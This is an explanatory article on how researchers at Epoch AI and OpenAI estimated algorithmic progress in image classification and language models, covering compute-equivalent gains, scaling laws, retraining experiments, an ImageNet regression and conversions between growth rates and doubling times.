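# Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification and language models

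## Measuring better algorithms in units of compute

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. It comes from new network designs, new training procedures and better training data. Because it includes data, some researchers now prefer the broader term "software progress". Two studies have estimated how quickly this requirement falls. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied models that sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, into categories. They estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict text and estimated a halving about every eight months, with an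 interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The lead authors worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the language study also had co-authors at MIT and Northeastern University. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho explains why these estimates matter. He writes that if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls this fast, leading developers reach new capabilities sooner than their hardware alone would allow, others catch up soon afterwards on smaller budgets, and AI systems that do AI research might speed up their own improvement.

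### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A faster or cheaper chip doesn't change the count for a given run, so the unit is useful for separating progress in algorithms from progress in hardware.

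Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four more in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. The compute needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is therefore $C \approx 6ND$. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

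Erdil and Besiroglu measured the performance of image classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the program's first guess is right. Language models need a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss. Before each token of a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a guess among ten equally likely tokens, and it corresponds to a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better.

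Loss falls as models and datasets grow, and it falls regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it, which they call a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their law, usually known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it, is the one from which Ho and colleagues started:

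$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. With the fitted constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the billion-parameter model above has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58, a perplexity of about 13.

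A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. If the developer splits every budget in the best way, the two penalties merge into a single power of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the result the other way round, as the compute needed for a given loss:

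$$C = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L - 1.69)^{6.5}}$$

The quantity in brackets is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Because the exponent is large, halving this loss takes about 90 times the compute.

### What an innovation is worth in compute

Researchers mostly report advances in the units of whatever test they used, and gains in those units are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a far greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. In older parts of computer science, people rank algorithms by how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, so they can calculate how much better one sorting method is than another. Researchers can't do this for neural networks because they have no clean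 measure of how hard a photograph or a paragraph is. They can instead hold the result fixed and measure the compute needed to reach it.

The name for an innovation's worth in this unit, the compute-equivalent gain, comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their subject was what people do to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They wanted to know how ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics test compares with ten percent lower perplexity, and they used training compute as the common currency. The recipe goes as follows:

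1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance with the enhancement, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In their toy example the answer is 5. Real cases are harder because step 3 requires a model that usually nobody has trained. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues could say only that the gain was above 20 on those tests. They also warn that such a gain is often narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while 20 times the training compute would help with nearly everything.

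Ho and colleagues carried the term over to pre-training, the first, large stage of training on general text. The Chinchilla law makes the calculation easy to follow there. Take the model with a loss of 2.58, whose reducible loss is 0.89. Suppose someone rearranges its layers and, with the same compute, the loss drops to 2.49. The reducible part is now 0.80, a tenth lower. How much compute would the old arrangement have needed to reach 2.49? The constant in the formula cancels, which leaves

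$$\left(\frac{0.89}{0.80}\right)^{6.5} \approx 2.$$

The innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, even though perplexity has only fallen from 13.2 to 12.1. Because small changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute, a 5% error in the reducible loss changes the estimated gain by nearly 40%.

### Effective compute and yearly rates

A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. It is the amount of compute needed to get the same result with the reference year's algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it doubles three times in two years, so a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP relative to the algorithms of two years earlier.

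Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, gave an early version of the idea. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. By the end of that period, researchers also needed 25 times less compute to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Because researchers had more compute and each unit of it did more, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two factors to get a combined gain of 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

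If effective compute doubles every T months, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every T months, and effective compute grows by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ per year. The table compares the estimates with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer hardware doubles in power about every two years.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
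| Moore's law | 24 months | 1.4 | 32 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 16 months | 1.7 | 180 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classification | 9 months | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 8 months | 2.8 | 33,000 |

The last column is calculated by compounding, and nobody has observed the compute needed for a single result fall 33,000-fold over a decade. It does show how much a few months' difference in the doubling time matters. The confidence intervals convert in the same way. The language study's interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. For images, 4 to 25 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 8 and 1.4, and the lower figure matches Moore's law. A yearly factor $g$ converts back to a doubling time of $12 \ln 2 / \ln g$ months, so threefold a year is a doubling every 7.6 months, and tenfold a year is one every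 3.6.

### The assumption behind a single number

A yearly factor of 2.8 is assumed to hold for both a student with one graphics card and a company with a warehouse of them. This is a strong assumption, because it means that when performance is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, an innovation shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its slope. The layer trick above fits this assumption if it removes a tenth of the reducible loss at every budget, because the ratio in the calculation is then the same everywhere and the gain is always 2.

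*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in its main estimates, but it also describes an alternative in which an innovation can change the slope, so that its gain depends on the compute budget. As an invented example, reducible loss might fall with compute to the power 0.15 under an old algorithm and 0.20 under a new one, with the two performing equally well at some small budget. The new algorithm offers no gain at that budget. At 10,000 times the budget, it matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, a gain of 10. At 100 million times, the gain is 100. No single multiplier describes this innovation, and a researcher who tracked the largest models as they grew would see efficiency rise every year even if nobody invented anything further. Gundlach and colleagues report evidence from small training runs that the move to the transformer, the design behind today's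 language models, did change the slope.

Ho had raised the problem in June 2024 in a short post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. He asked which is larger, the extra compute that 2020's algorithms would need to match those of 2024, or the compute that 2024's algorithms could save while still matching those of 2020. People often treat these as the same quantity. They are equal if the curves are parallel, but they differ with the invented slopes. At 10,000 times the small budget, the new algorithm can match the old one with a tenth of the compute, while the old one needs about 22 times more compute to match the new one. Davidson and colleagues' method scales the old model up. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by imagining 2012's models scaled up to the standard of 2018, but the 25 they put into the product came from training newer networks only to AlexNet's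 accuracy, and they suspected it was too low for the models they cared about.

Ho also asks in the post what "a level of performance" means. Log perplexity has fallen fairly steadily over the years. The length of text that a model can take in at once grew slowly until about 2022, then rose sharply after the arrival of a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another. The pace of progress would look quite different if it were measured by text length instead of log perplexity.

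Even with one dataset and one measure, the estimate depends on the chosen performance level. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu report that the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 for 84% and 0.67 for 88%. The requirement therefore falls by a factor of about 3 per year at 60% and about 250,000 at 88%. If the curves were parallel, the rate would be the same at every level. An easy target makes old algorithms look better, because they can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target may be out of reach for an old algorithm with any amount of compute, and then new algorithms get almost all the credit. An accuracy of 88% was about the limit for the best models of the time (a leading one trained without extra data reached around 87%), so the figure of 250,000 is better read as a sign that the method has broken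 down than as a rate of progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one statistical model to many published results at once and deriving the rate of progress from the fitted coefficients. Ho, who used the same approach for language models, says that it in effect averages over thresholds. He also acknowledges that the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

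## Retraining models to a fixed level of accuracy

The most direct way to measure progress in units of compute is to pick a result, train old and new models until each one reaches it, and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 with image classifiers, and Erdil and Besiroglu set out to improve on their design two years later. Hernandez and Brown's target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which they put at 79.1%. This is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, so it is more lenient than top-1.

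### What Hernandez and Brown counted

For most of the models, Hernandez and Brown used example code from PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, and kept most of its recommended settings. They trained every model on the same ImageNet photographs, so better data can't explain any of the gain. They calculated the compute for each model by multiplying the operations per training image, the number of images in the training set (1.28 million), and the number of epochs, or passes through the set, that the model needed to reach 79.1% accuracy.

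AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The number of images cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44.$$

The table gives the same calculation for some of the other models.

| Model | Year | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
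| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Designers reduced training compute by cutting the number of passes through the training data or the compute used in each pass. GoogLeNet uses more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needs only a small fraction as many passes, while ShuffleNet's advantage comes mostly from using less compute per pass. VGG-11 ends up much more accurate than AlexNet but needs more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. This measure doesn't count gains beyond that level.

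A 44-fold reduction in seven years is about five and a half halvings, and Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time for efficiency as 16 months. Moore's law would have yielded a factor of 11 over the same period. The designers of the last model in the series found it partly by automated search over many candidate networks, but the count covers only the final training run. Leaving that model out hardly changes the pace, since ShuffleNet v2's factor of 25 in six years also gives a doubling time of roughly 16 months.

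### How firm the factor of 44 is

The estimate is sensitive to the choice of target accuracy. AlexNet had nearly finished learning by epoch 62, when its accuracy was 78.8%. Hernandez and Brown note that if training had stopped there, the same method would have given a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, and a doubling time of about 17 months.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, made a bigger difference. The standard recipe cuts it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the newer models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the cut with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. With the smooth schedule, ResNet-50 needs 8 epochs. At 31 epochs, it would have appeared to need more compute than AlexNet. The change seems fair, since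 the old schedule obscured how quickly the newer networks could learn, and it barely affected their final accuracy. But it means the measured gains reflect the whole training recipe as much as the network design.

Further tuning could only have increased the gains, because researchers had optimised AlexNet for AlexNet-level accuracy but had built the later models to do well at the end of a much longer run. In 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, a 2020 podcast interview, Hernandez argues that this neglect has an advantage, because nobody had distorted the number by trying to improve it. He adds that the AI researchers he talked to had expected a factor of around 10.

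He also calls the result a floor because the series starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari games, to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did. Nobody will run that experiment, so retraining can measure only how much the compute needed for a result falls after someone first achieves it.

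### Translation and games

Outside image classification, Hernandez and Brown mostly calculated gains from published figures instead of retraining anything. Their largest is for translation from English to French. The transformer of 2017 needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a neural translation system from 2014, to match its quality, which is a doubling every six months. They estimated that Seq2Seq had used $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The smaller of two transformers had used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ in total, and its creators told them that it had drawn level about 20% of the way through training:

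$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61.$$

The comparison is less clean than the one for images. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records that the company started alongside the study, describes the Seq2Seq baseline as an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier analysis of training compute, puts a single Seq2Seq network at 7.3 to 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a fifth of the figure in the calculation. The calculation therefore compares one transformer with roughly five networks. This is legitimate because the ensemble achieved the score, but a single network would have scored only a little lower with far less compute. Some of the 61-fold reduction in compute probably reflects the baseline's use of an ensemble.

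The remaining comparisons cover much shorter periods:

| Old system | New system | Task | Reduction in compute | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Transformer | English–French translation | 9 | 1 year |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8 | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, a video game | 5 | 2 months |

The Dota result would mean a doubling every 25 days, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend. One team was repeating its own work, and the first run had used more compute partly because the game's publisher kept changing the game during the ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown distinguish the Go and Dota rates from rates that a whole research field sustains for years. The short comparisons do support their suspicion that 16 months is slow by the standards of AI generally, and most of that support comes from translation.

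### Does the choice of accuracy explain the gap?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about nine months for the same task. Their first explanation for the difference is the threshold, since AlexNet's accuracy is easy to reach by later standards. The table lists all their halving times, and its last column compounds each one over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown covered.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Implied reduction over seven years |
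|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1,900 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 5,900 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 53,000 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 5 × 10³⁷ |

The halving times are predictions from the regression that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to published results, and nobody trained models to these accuracy levels to check them. The 88% row is so extreme because the fitted formula has a ceiling on accuracy. For a training set the size of ImageNet, the published coefficients imply that no amount of compute could have achieved more than about 86% in 2012, and that 88% became achievable only around 2023. Near this ceiling, the predicted halving time depends mostly on where the formula places the ceiling.

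According to the model, however, the choice of accuracy threshold doesn't explain the gap between halving times of nine months and 16. PyTorch reports that its copy of AlexNet, with a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, has a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. Hernandez and Brown's target therefore lies just below the table's first row, where the model gives a halving time of 7.72 months. With the published coefficients, the halving time levels off at about eight months for even easier targets. If the threshold explained the gap, the model would give about 16 months at AlexNet's level and nine only at harder ones, but it gives less than eight at both.

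At this level of accuracy, retraining found a saving of a factor of 44, while the regression implies a factor of roughly 1,900. To save that much, EfficientNet-b0 would have to match AlexNet after a single pass through less than a tenth of the training set, but it needed four passes through the full set. Better tuning would have narrowed the difference, but it seems unlikely to provide a further factor of 40. It seems more likely that the regression is wrong here, because a saving of 1,900 means training runs far smaller than AlexNet's, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their model may not extrapolate well far from the data it was fitted to.

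In the table, raising the accuracy threshold from 60% to 84% shortens the halving time by about 30%. The same proportional change would reduce the retraining result from 16 months to 11, so the objection that a harder threshold would have changed the result has some merit, but only for targets close to the best accuracy of the period.

Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, and repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. They report a tenfold gain in four years and a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as before. These figures are not good evidence against the objection because they are inconsistent. A tenfold gain in four years implies a doubling time of about 14 months. The compute listed for the two models in OpenAI's record of results differs by a factor of 23, which would imply a doubling time of about 11 months. Hernandez and Brown call their investigation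 of this accuracy level shallow, and it leaves the question open.

### Old models and new libraries

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation concerns training software. Researchers who retrain a 2012 network years later use current libraries, such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which contains fast routines for the standard steps of a neural network. The old network also benefits from this software, so the comparison misses that part of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu left reimplementations out of their own dataset partly for this reason.

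Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the argument fails. It would be sound if they had measured hours or dollars. If a new version of cuDNN trained AlexNet in half the time, the network would still make 90 passes through the training set at 0.77 billion operations per image, and its training compute would be the same. Hernandez and Brown list better use of graphics chips among the gains they don't account for, and they were right to leave it out, given the definition of training compute.

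A reimplementation can still make the estimate of progress too high or too low if it changes how many epochs a network needs or how accurate it becomes. Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet started training from better initial parameter values than the original, which would help the old model and make progress look smaller. But the copy reached a top-5 accuracy of only about 79%, while the 2012 paper reported 83%. Part of that difference may come from testing, since Hernandez and Brown showed each network a single central crop of every test image and not all of the original papers did. If the original network really was more accurate than the copy, though, newer models had an easier target than the original would have set, and the factor of 44 is too high.

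Faster libraries could distort the regression more easily than the retraining. Erdil and Besiroglu generally estimated a model's compute by counting operations, based on its architecture and the length of its training. Their appendix also describes a fallback method, which multiplies the training time by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate, often 30%. If better software raises the true rate to 45%, the chips perform one and a half times as many operations per hour, but the estimate still assumes 30%. The newer model then appears to have used less compute than it did, and the gain from faster software is counted as algorithmic progress. OpenAI had used both methods for AlexNet and got results within about 10% of each other, but warned that the time-based method can easily be off by a factor of 2.

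Neither explanation is enough to explain the difference between 16 months and nine. The two results may not conflict, though, since the wide interval around the nine-month estimate easily includes 16. Further retraining might have reduced the uncertainty, and Hernandez and Brown invited other researchers to submit new efficiency records for the public list when they announced their study in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. The list, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), was last updated in June 2020, less than two months after the company created it, and its newest entry is still EfficientNet.

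## A regression on ImageNet classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation that predicts a published classifier's accuracy from its training compute, amount of training data and date. The nine-month figure comes from the ratio of two of the equation's coefficients.

### The dataset

ImageNet's pictures come from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted them into 1,000 categories. In 2010, when researchers began competing on it, the winning program was not a neural network, and its five guesses missed the right label for 28.2% of the test images. AlexNet cut this to 16.4% in 2012, and the regression counts its years from 2012.

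A classifier's training compute is much harder to find in an old paper than its accuracy. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues searched the literature by hand and found 166 ImageNet models in 127 papers. They could determine the number of operations per pass through the network for only 62 models, and the hardware and running time for only 43. Erdil and Besiroglu extended this collection to over a hundred models, according to their summary for Epoch AI, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022).

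They estimated training compute mainly by counting operations, as Hernandez and Brown had done. They used at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper share most of their methods and ten variants of one design would otherwise count as ten pieces of evidence. They excluded reimplementations of older designs. They also excluded networks found by automated architecture search, because counting the operations in the final training run leaves out the compute used for the search.

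### The equation

For a classifier from year $Y$, trained with compute $C$ on $D$ images, the predicted accuracy is

$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln C\big) \times \sigma\big(\beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(Y-2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln D\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term depends on compute and the second on data. Since the equation multiplies them, either can limit accuracy. If the data term is 0.86, no amount of compute will raise accuracy above 86%.

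The equation represents algorithmic progress with the year variable. A later date and more compute both raise the number inside the first bracket, so each passing year has the same effect on that term as multiplying compute by a constant factor. This provides a measure of effective compute. The second bracket does the same for data.

The equation looks unlike the scaling laws for language models, but it is closely related to them. When $x$ is large, $\sigma(x)$ is close to $1 - e^{-x}$. If both terms are near 1, their product is therefore close to 1 minus two small errors, and the classifier's error rate becomes

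$$1 - P \approx \frac{A\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-2012)}}{C^{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}} + \frac{B\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-2012)}}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}$$

This has the same form as the Chinchilla law, except that compute replaces the number of parameters and both penalties shrink over time. The approximation is good for accurate classifiers and poor for early ones. It gives 0.89 where a logistic term equals 0.9, but 0.57 where the term equals 0.7. The regression used the full logistic form, so the approximation doesn't affect its results.

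Unlike the Chinchilla law, the equation has no term for irreducible error, so it predicts 100% accuracy with unlimited compute and data. In the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the web forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors estimated that 1–2% of ImageNet's images are mislabeled, which would put perfect accuracy out of reach. The best models were then at about 90%, so the author expected the omission to do little harm to estimates of past progress.

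### Telling better algorithms from bigger budgets

Compute budgets grew over the same years in which algorithms improved, but they also varied within each year. Without that variation, the regression could not separate the effect of compute on accuracy from the effect of better algorithms. The effect of compute can be estimated from classifiers of the same age that used different amounts of it, and the effect of the research done between two years from classifiers of different ages that used similar amounts.

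The equation also assumes that compute and better algorithms can replace each other, so doubling compute has the same effect on the compute term as doubling algorithmic efficiency. But each might be worth more when combined with the other. For example, a training method may help only a network that is large enough to use it. The author on LessWrong acknowledged that the model assumed the two were substitutes and that the data had not shown this. Departures from the assumption would probably be noticeable only in extreme combinations that people rarely train, such as a 2012 design with a 2022 budget. For combinations close to the usual ones, an equation that allowed for the interaction would fit about as well.

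The lack of unusual combinations may also bias the result. Techniques built for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and few researchers work hard to get the best accuracy from very little compute. Low-compute models in the dataset are then less accurate than they could have been, so the regression overstates how much accuracy depends on compute. This would make the estimated doubling time too long.

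### Priors and resampling

The fitting procedure looks for the coefficients that make the published accuracies most probable. With this dataset, it often finds several very different sets of coefficients that fit about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this to the small size and poor quality of the data.

They therefore needed priors, which are assumptions made before fitting about which coefficient values are plausible. A prior lowers the peaks at implausible values, so the fitting procedure is more likely to settle on a sensible one. The drawback is that the answer depends on these assumptions as well as on the models in the dataset.

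Several peaks also spoil the usual way of calculating uncertainty, which looks at how sharply the landscape curves around a single peak. Erdil and Besiroglu used a bootstrap instead. It goes as follows:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original one, allowing repeats, so that some models appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the equation to the new dataset.
3. Calculate the doubling time from the new coefficients.
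4. Repeat many times and see how widely the answers spread.

In 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the version of the equation, a different peak came out highest. The coefficients then took quite different values, which greatly inflated the standard errors. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against interpreting those errors as if the estimates followed a bell curve, because the distributions are lopsided and some have more than one hump. They therefore report intervals alongside the standard errors.

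A small share of stray fits can also affect the intervals. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the answers at each end, so if most of the strays fall on one side, they could determine where that end lies. The paper labels its intervals as 95% in the table of coefficients but as 90% in an appendix. If the appendix is right, the true 95% intervals are wider than the printed ones.

### From two coefficients to nine months

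The central estimates are $\alpha_{\text{compute}} = 0.154$ and $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.159$. Doubling the compute adds $0.154 \times \ln 2$, or 0.107, to the number inside the first bracket. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159. Progress therefore does the work of one doubling in

$$\frac{\ln 2 \times 0.154}{0.159} \approx 0.67 \text{ years} \approx 8.1 \text{ months}$$

The same exchange rate between compute and time applies to other amounts. Suppose that in 2012 the number inside the first bracket is 1, which makes the compute term 0.73, and that the data term is 0.86. The predicted accuracy is then 63%, close to what Erdil and Besiroglu report for AlexNet. Ten times the compute adds 0.35 to the bracket and raises the accuracy to 68%. Waiting 2.2 years with the original budget has the same effect, not counting the small improvement in the data term over that time.

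Thompson and colleagues had already estimated algorithmic progress with a much simpler regression. When they added a time trend to their ImageNet analysis, they found that three years of better algorithms was worth a tenfold increase in compute, which implies a doubling about every 11 months. They measured the compute for one pass through the network, which leaves out any saving from needing fewer passes, so one would expect a slower rate. They doubted that the trend would hold for the most accurate models. Erdil and Besiroglu built on the same data, so their similar result isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that their estimate doesn't depend entirely on the product of two logistic terms.

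The published figure is 8.95 months instead of 8.1 because it is the average of the bootstrap's doubling times, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is certain but $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is equally likely to be 0.080, 0.159 or 0.238. The average of $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is still 0.159, but the doubling times are 16.0, 8.1 and 5.4 months, which average 9.8, because the slow estimate raises the mean by more than the fast one lowers it. In the real data, the gap can be larger because a fit that attributes too much progress to compute attributes too little to time, making the numerator, $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$, too large and the denominator, $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, too small.

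The interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months is lopsided in the same way. Its upper end is about 16 months above the mean, while its lower end is only about five below. It is much more even in proportional terms, since the mean is 2.5 times the lower end and the upper end is 2.8 times the mean. The difference between 8.1 and 8.95 is tiny compared with this range, so it matters little which one is quoted.

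### Why 101% a year isn't a doubling

Erdil and Besiroglu also report that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by about 101% a year. Read in the ordinary way, this would imply a doubling time of just under 12 months, which would contradict their own estimate of nine months.

The percentage is the ratio $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ from a regression that uses natural logarithms, so a value of 1.01 means that the natural logarithm of effective compute grows by 1.01 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of $e^{1.01}$, or about 2.7, each year, which is a doubling every 8.2 months. Over a decade, this gives a gain of about 24,000, whereas misreading the figure as ordinary growth of 101% a year gives roughly 1,000.

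Later work uses the second interpretation of the result. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecast of when AI might transform the economy, restates it as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of $10^{0.4} \approx 2.5$. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same 0.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the same rate in natural logarithms, 0.92 a year ($e^{0.92} \approx 2.5$). All three figures match a nine-month doubling, so they confirm the units but add no new evidence about the rate. Epoch AI also gives an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling time of 4.7 to 14.8 months.

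The table converts the reported growth rates and their intervals into ordinary yearly factors.

| | Effective compute | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| Reported logarithmic growth per year | 101% | 38% |
| Reported interval | 25% to 215% | −47% to 134% |
| Yearly factor | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Interval for the yearly factor | 1.3 to 8.6 | 0.6 to 3.8 |

The compute column's intervals for growth rate and doubling time also don't match, although each can be calculated from the other. The growth interval corresponds to doubling times from 3.9 to 34 months, but the paper gives 3.55 to 25.40 months. Different sets of resampled datasets might explain the mismatch. The upper limits differ by more than eight months, so the upper limit is itself uncertain.

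### Saving compute or saving data

Some innovations let a network reach the same accuracy with fewer operations, and others let it learn as much from fewer images. Training on flipped and cropped copies of each image is a familiar example of the second kind. Erdil and Besiroglu call the first kind compute-augmenting and the second data-augmenting, and conclude that most progress on ImageNet was compute-augmenting.

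The growth rates in the table suggest that compute-augmenting innovations mattered more than data-augmenting ones, but they don't prove it, because a small expansion in effective data could greatly affect the accuracy of a classifier that is short of data. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, a method of dividing a result among its causes, to compare how much each kind of innovation contributed to accuracy. Across pairs of well-known models, compute-augmenting innovations accounted for between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting ones. In the summary, they put the compute-augmenting share of algorithmic progress at over 75%.

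The fitted equation also limits what better use of data can achieve. For classifiers trained on ImageNet alone, the data term sets the ceiling on accuracy, and a rise of only two percentage points in about 11 years implies a $\beta_{\text{year}}$ of about 0.016, a tenth of $\alpha_{\text{year}}$. A higher ceiling reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so even this slow rise brings the halving time below 8.1 months. The halving time falls slightly at 60% accuracy but about twelvefold at 88%, which is right at the ceiling.

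The interval for compute is entirely above zero, which is decent evidence that researchers learned to save compute. The interval for data runs from an effective loss of more than a third a year to almost a fourfold gain, so it includes both no progress and progress faster than the central estimate for compute. The Shapley values come from the same coefficients, so they don't reduce this uncertainty.

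Training data hardly varied across the models. More than half used exactly the same set of about a million images, as the author explained on LessWrong. Where researchers did add data, they usually trained first on a larger and more varied collection and then adjusted the network to ImageNet. This is different from having more ImageNet photographs, and adding a term to represent the difference didn't improve the regression. The regression therefore has little evidence for estimating the effect of more data, or how far innovations replaced data. It gives much stronger support to the claim that algorithms saved compute than to the claim that they saved little data.

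### A constant rate by assumption

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation assumes a constant rate of innovation, so, as they say themselves, their single doubling time for the whole decade is no evidence that the pace was constant. They could have estimated a separate level of efficiency for each year, but the dataset is small and most of its models come from the later years, so the yearly estimates would have been extremely noisy. They chose a method that might miss real changes in pace because the alternative would have found many spurious ones.

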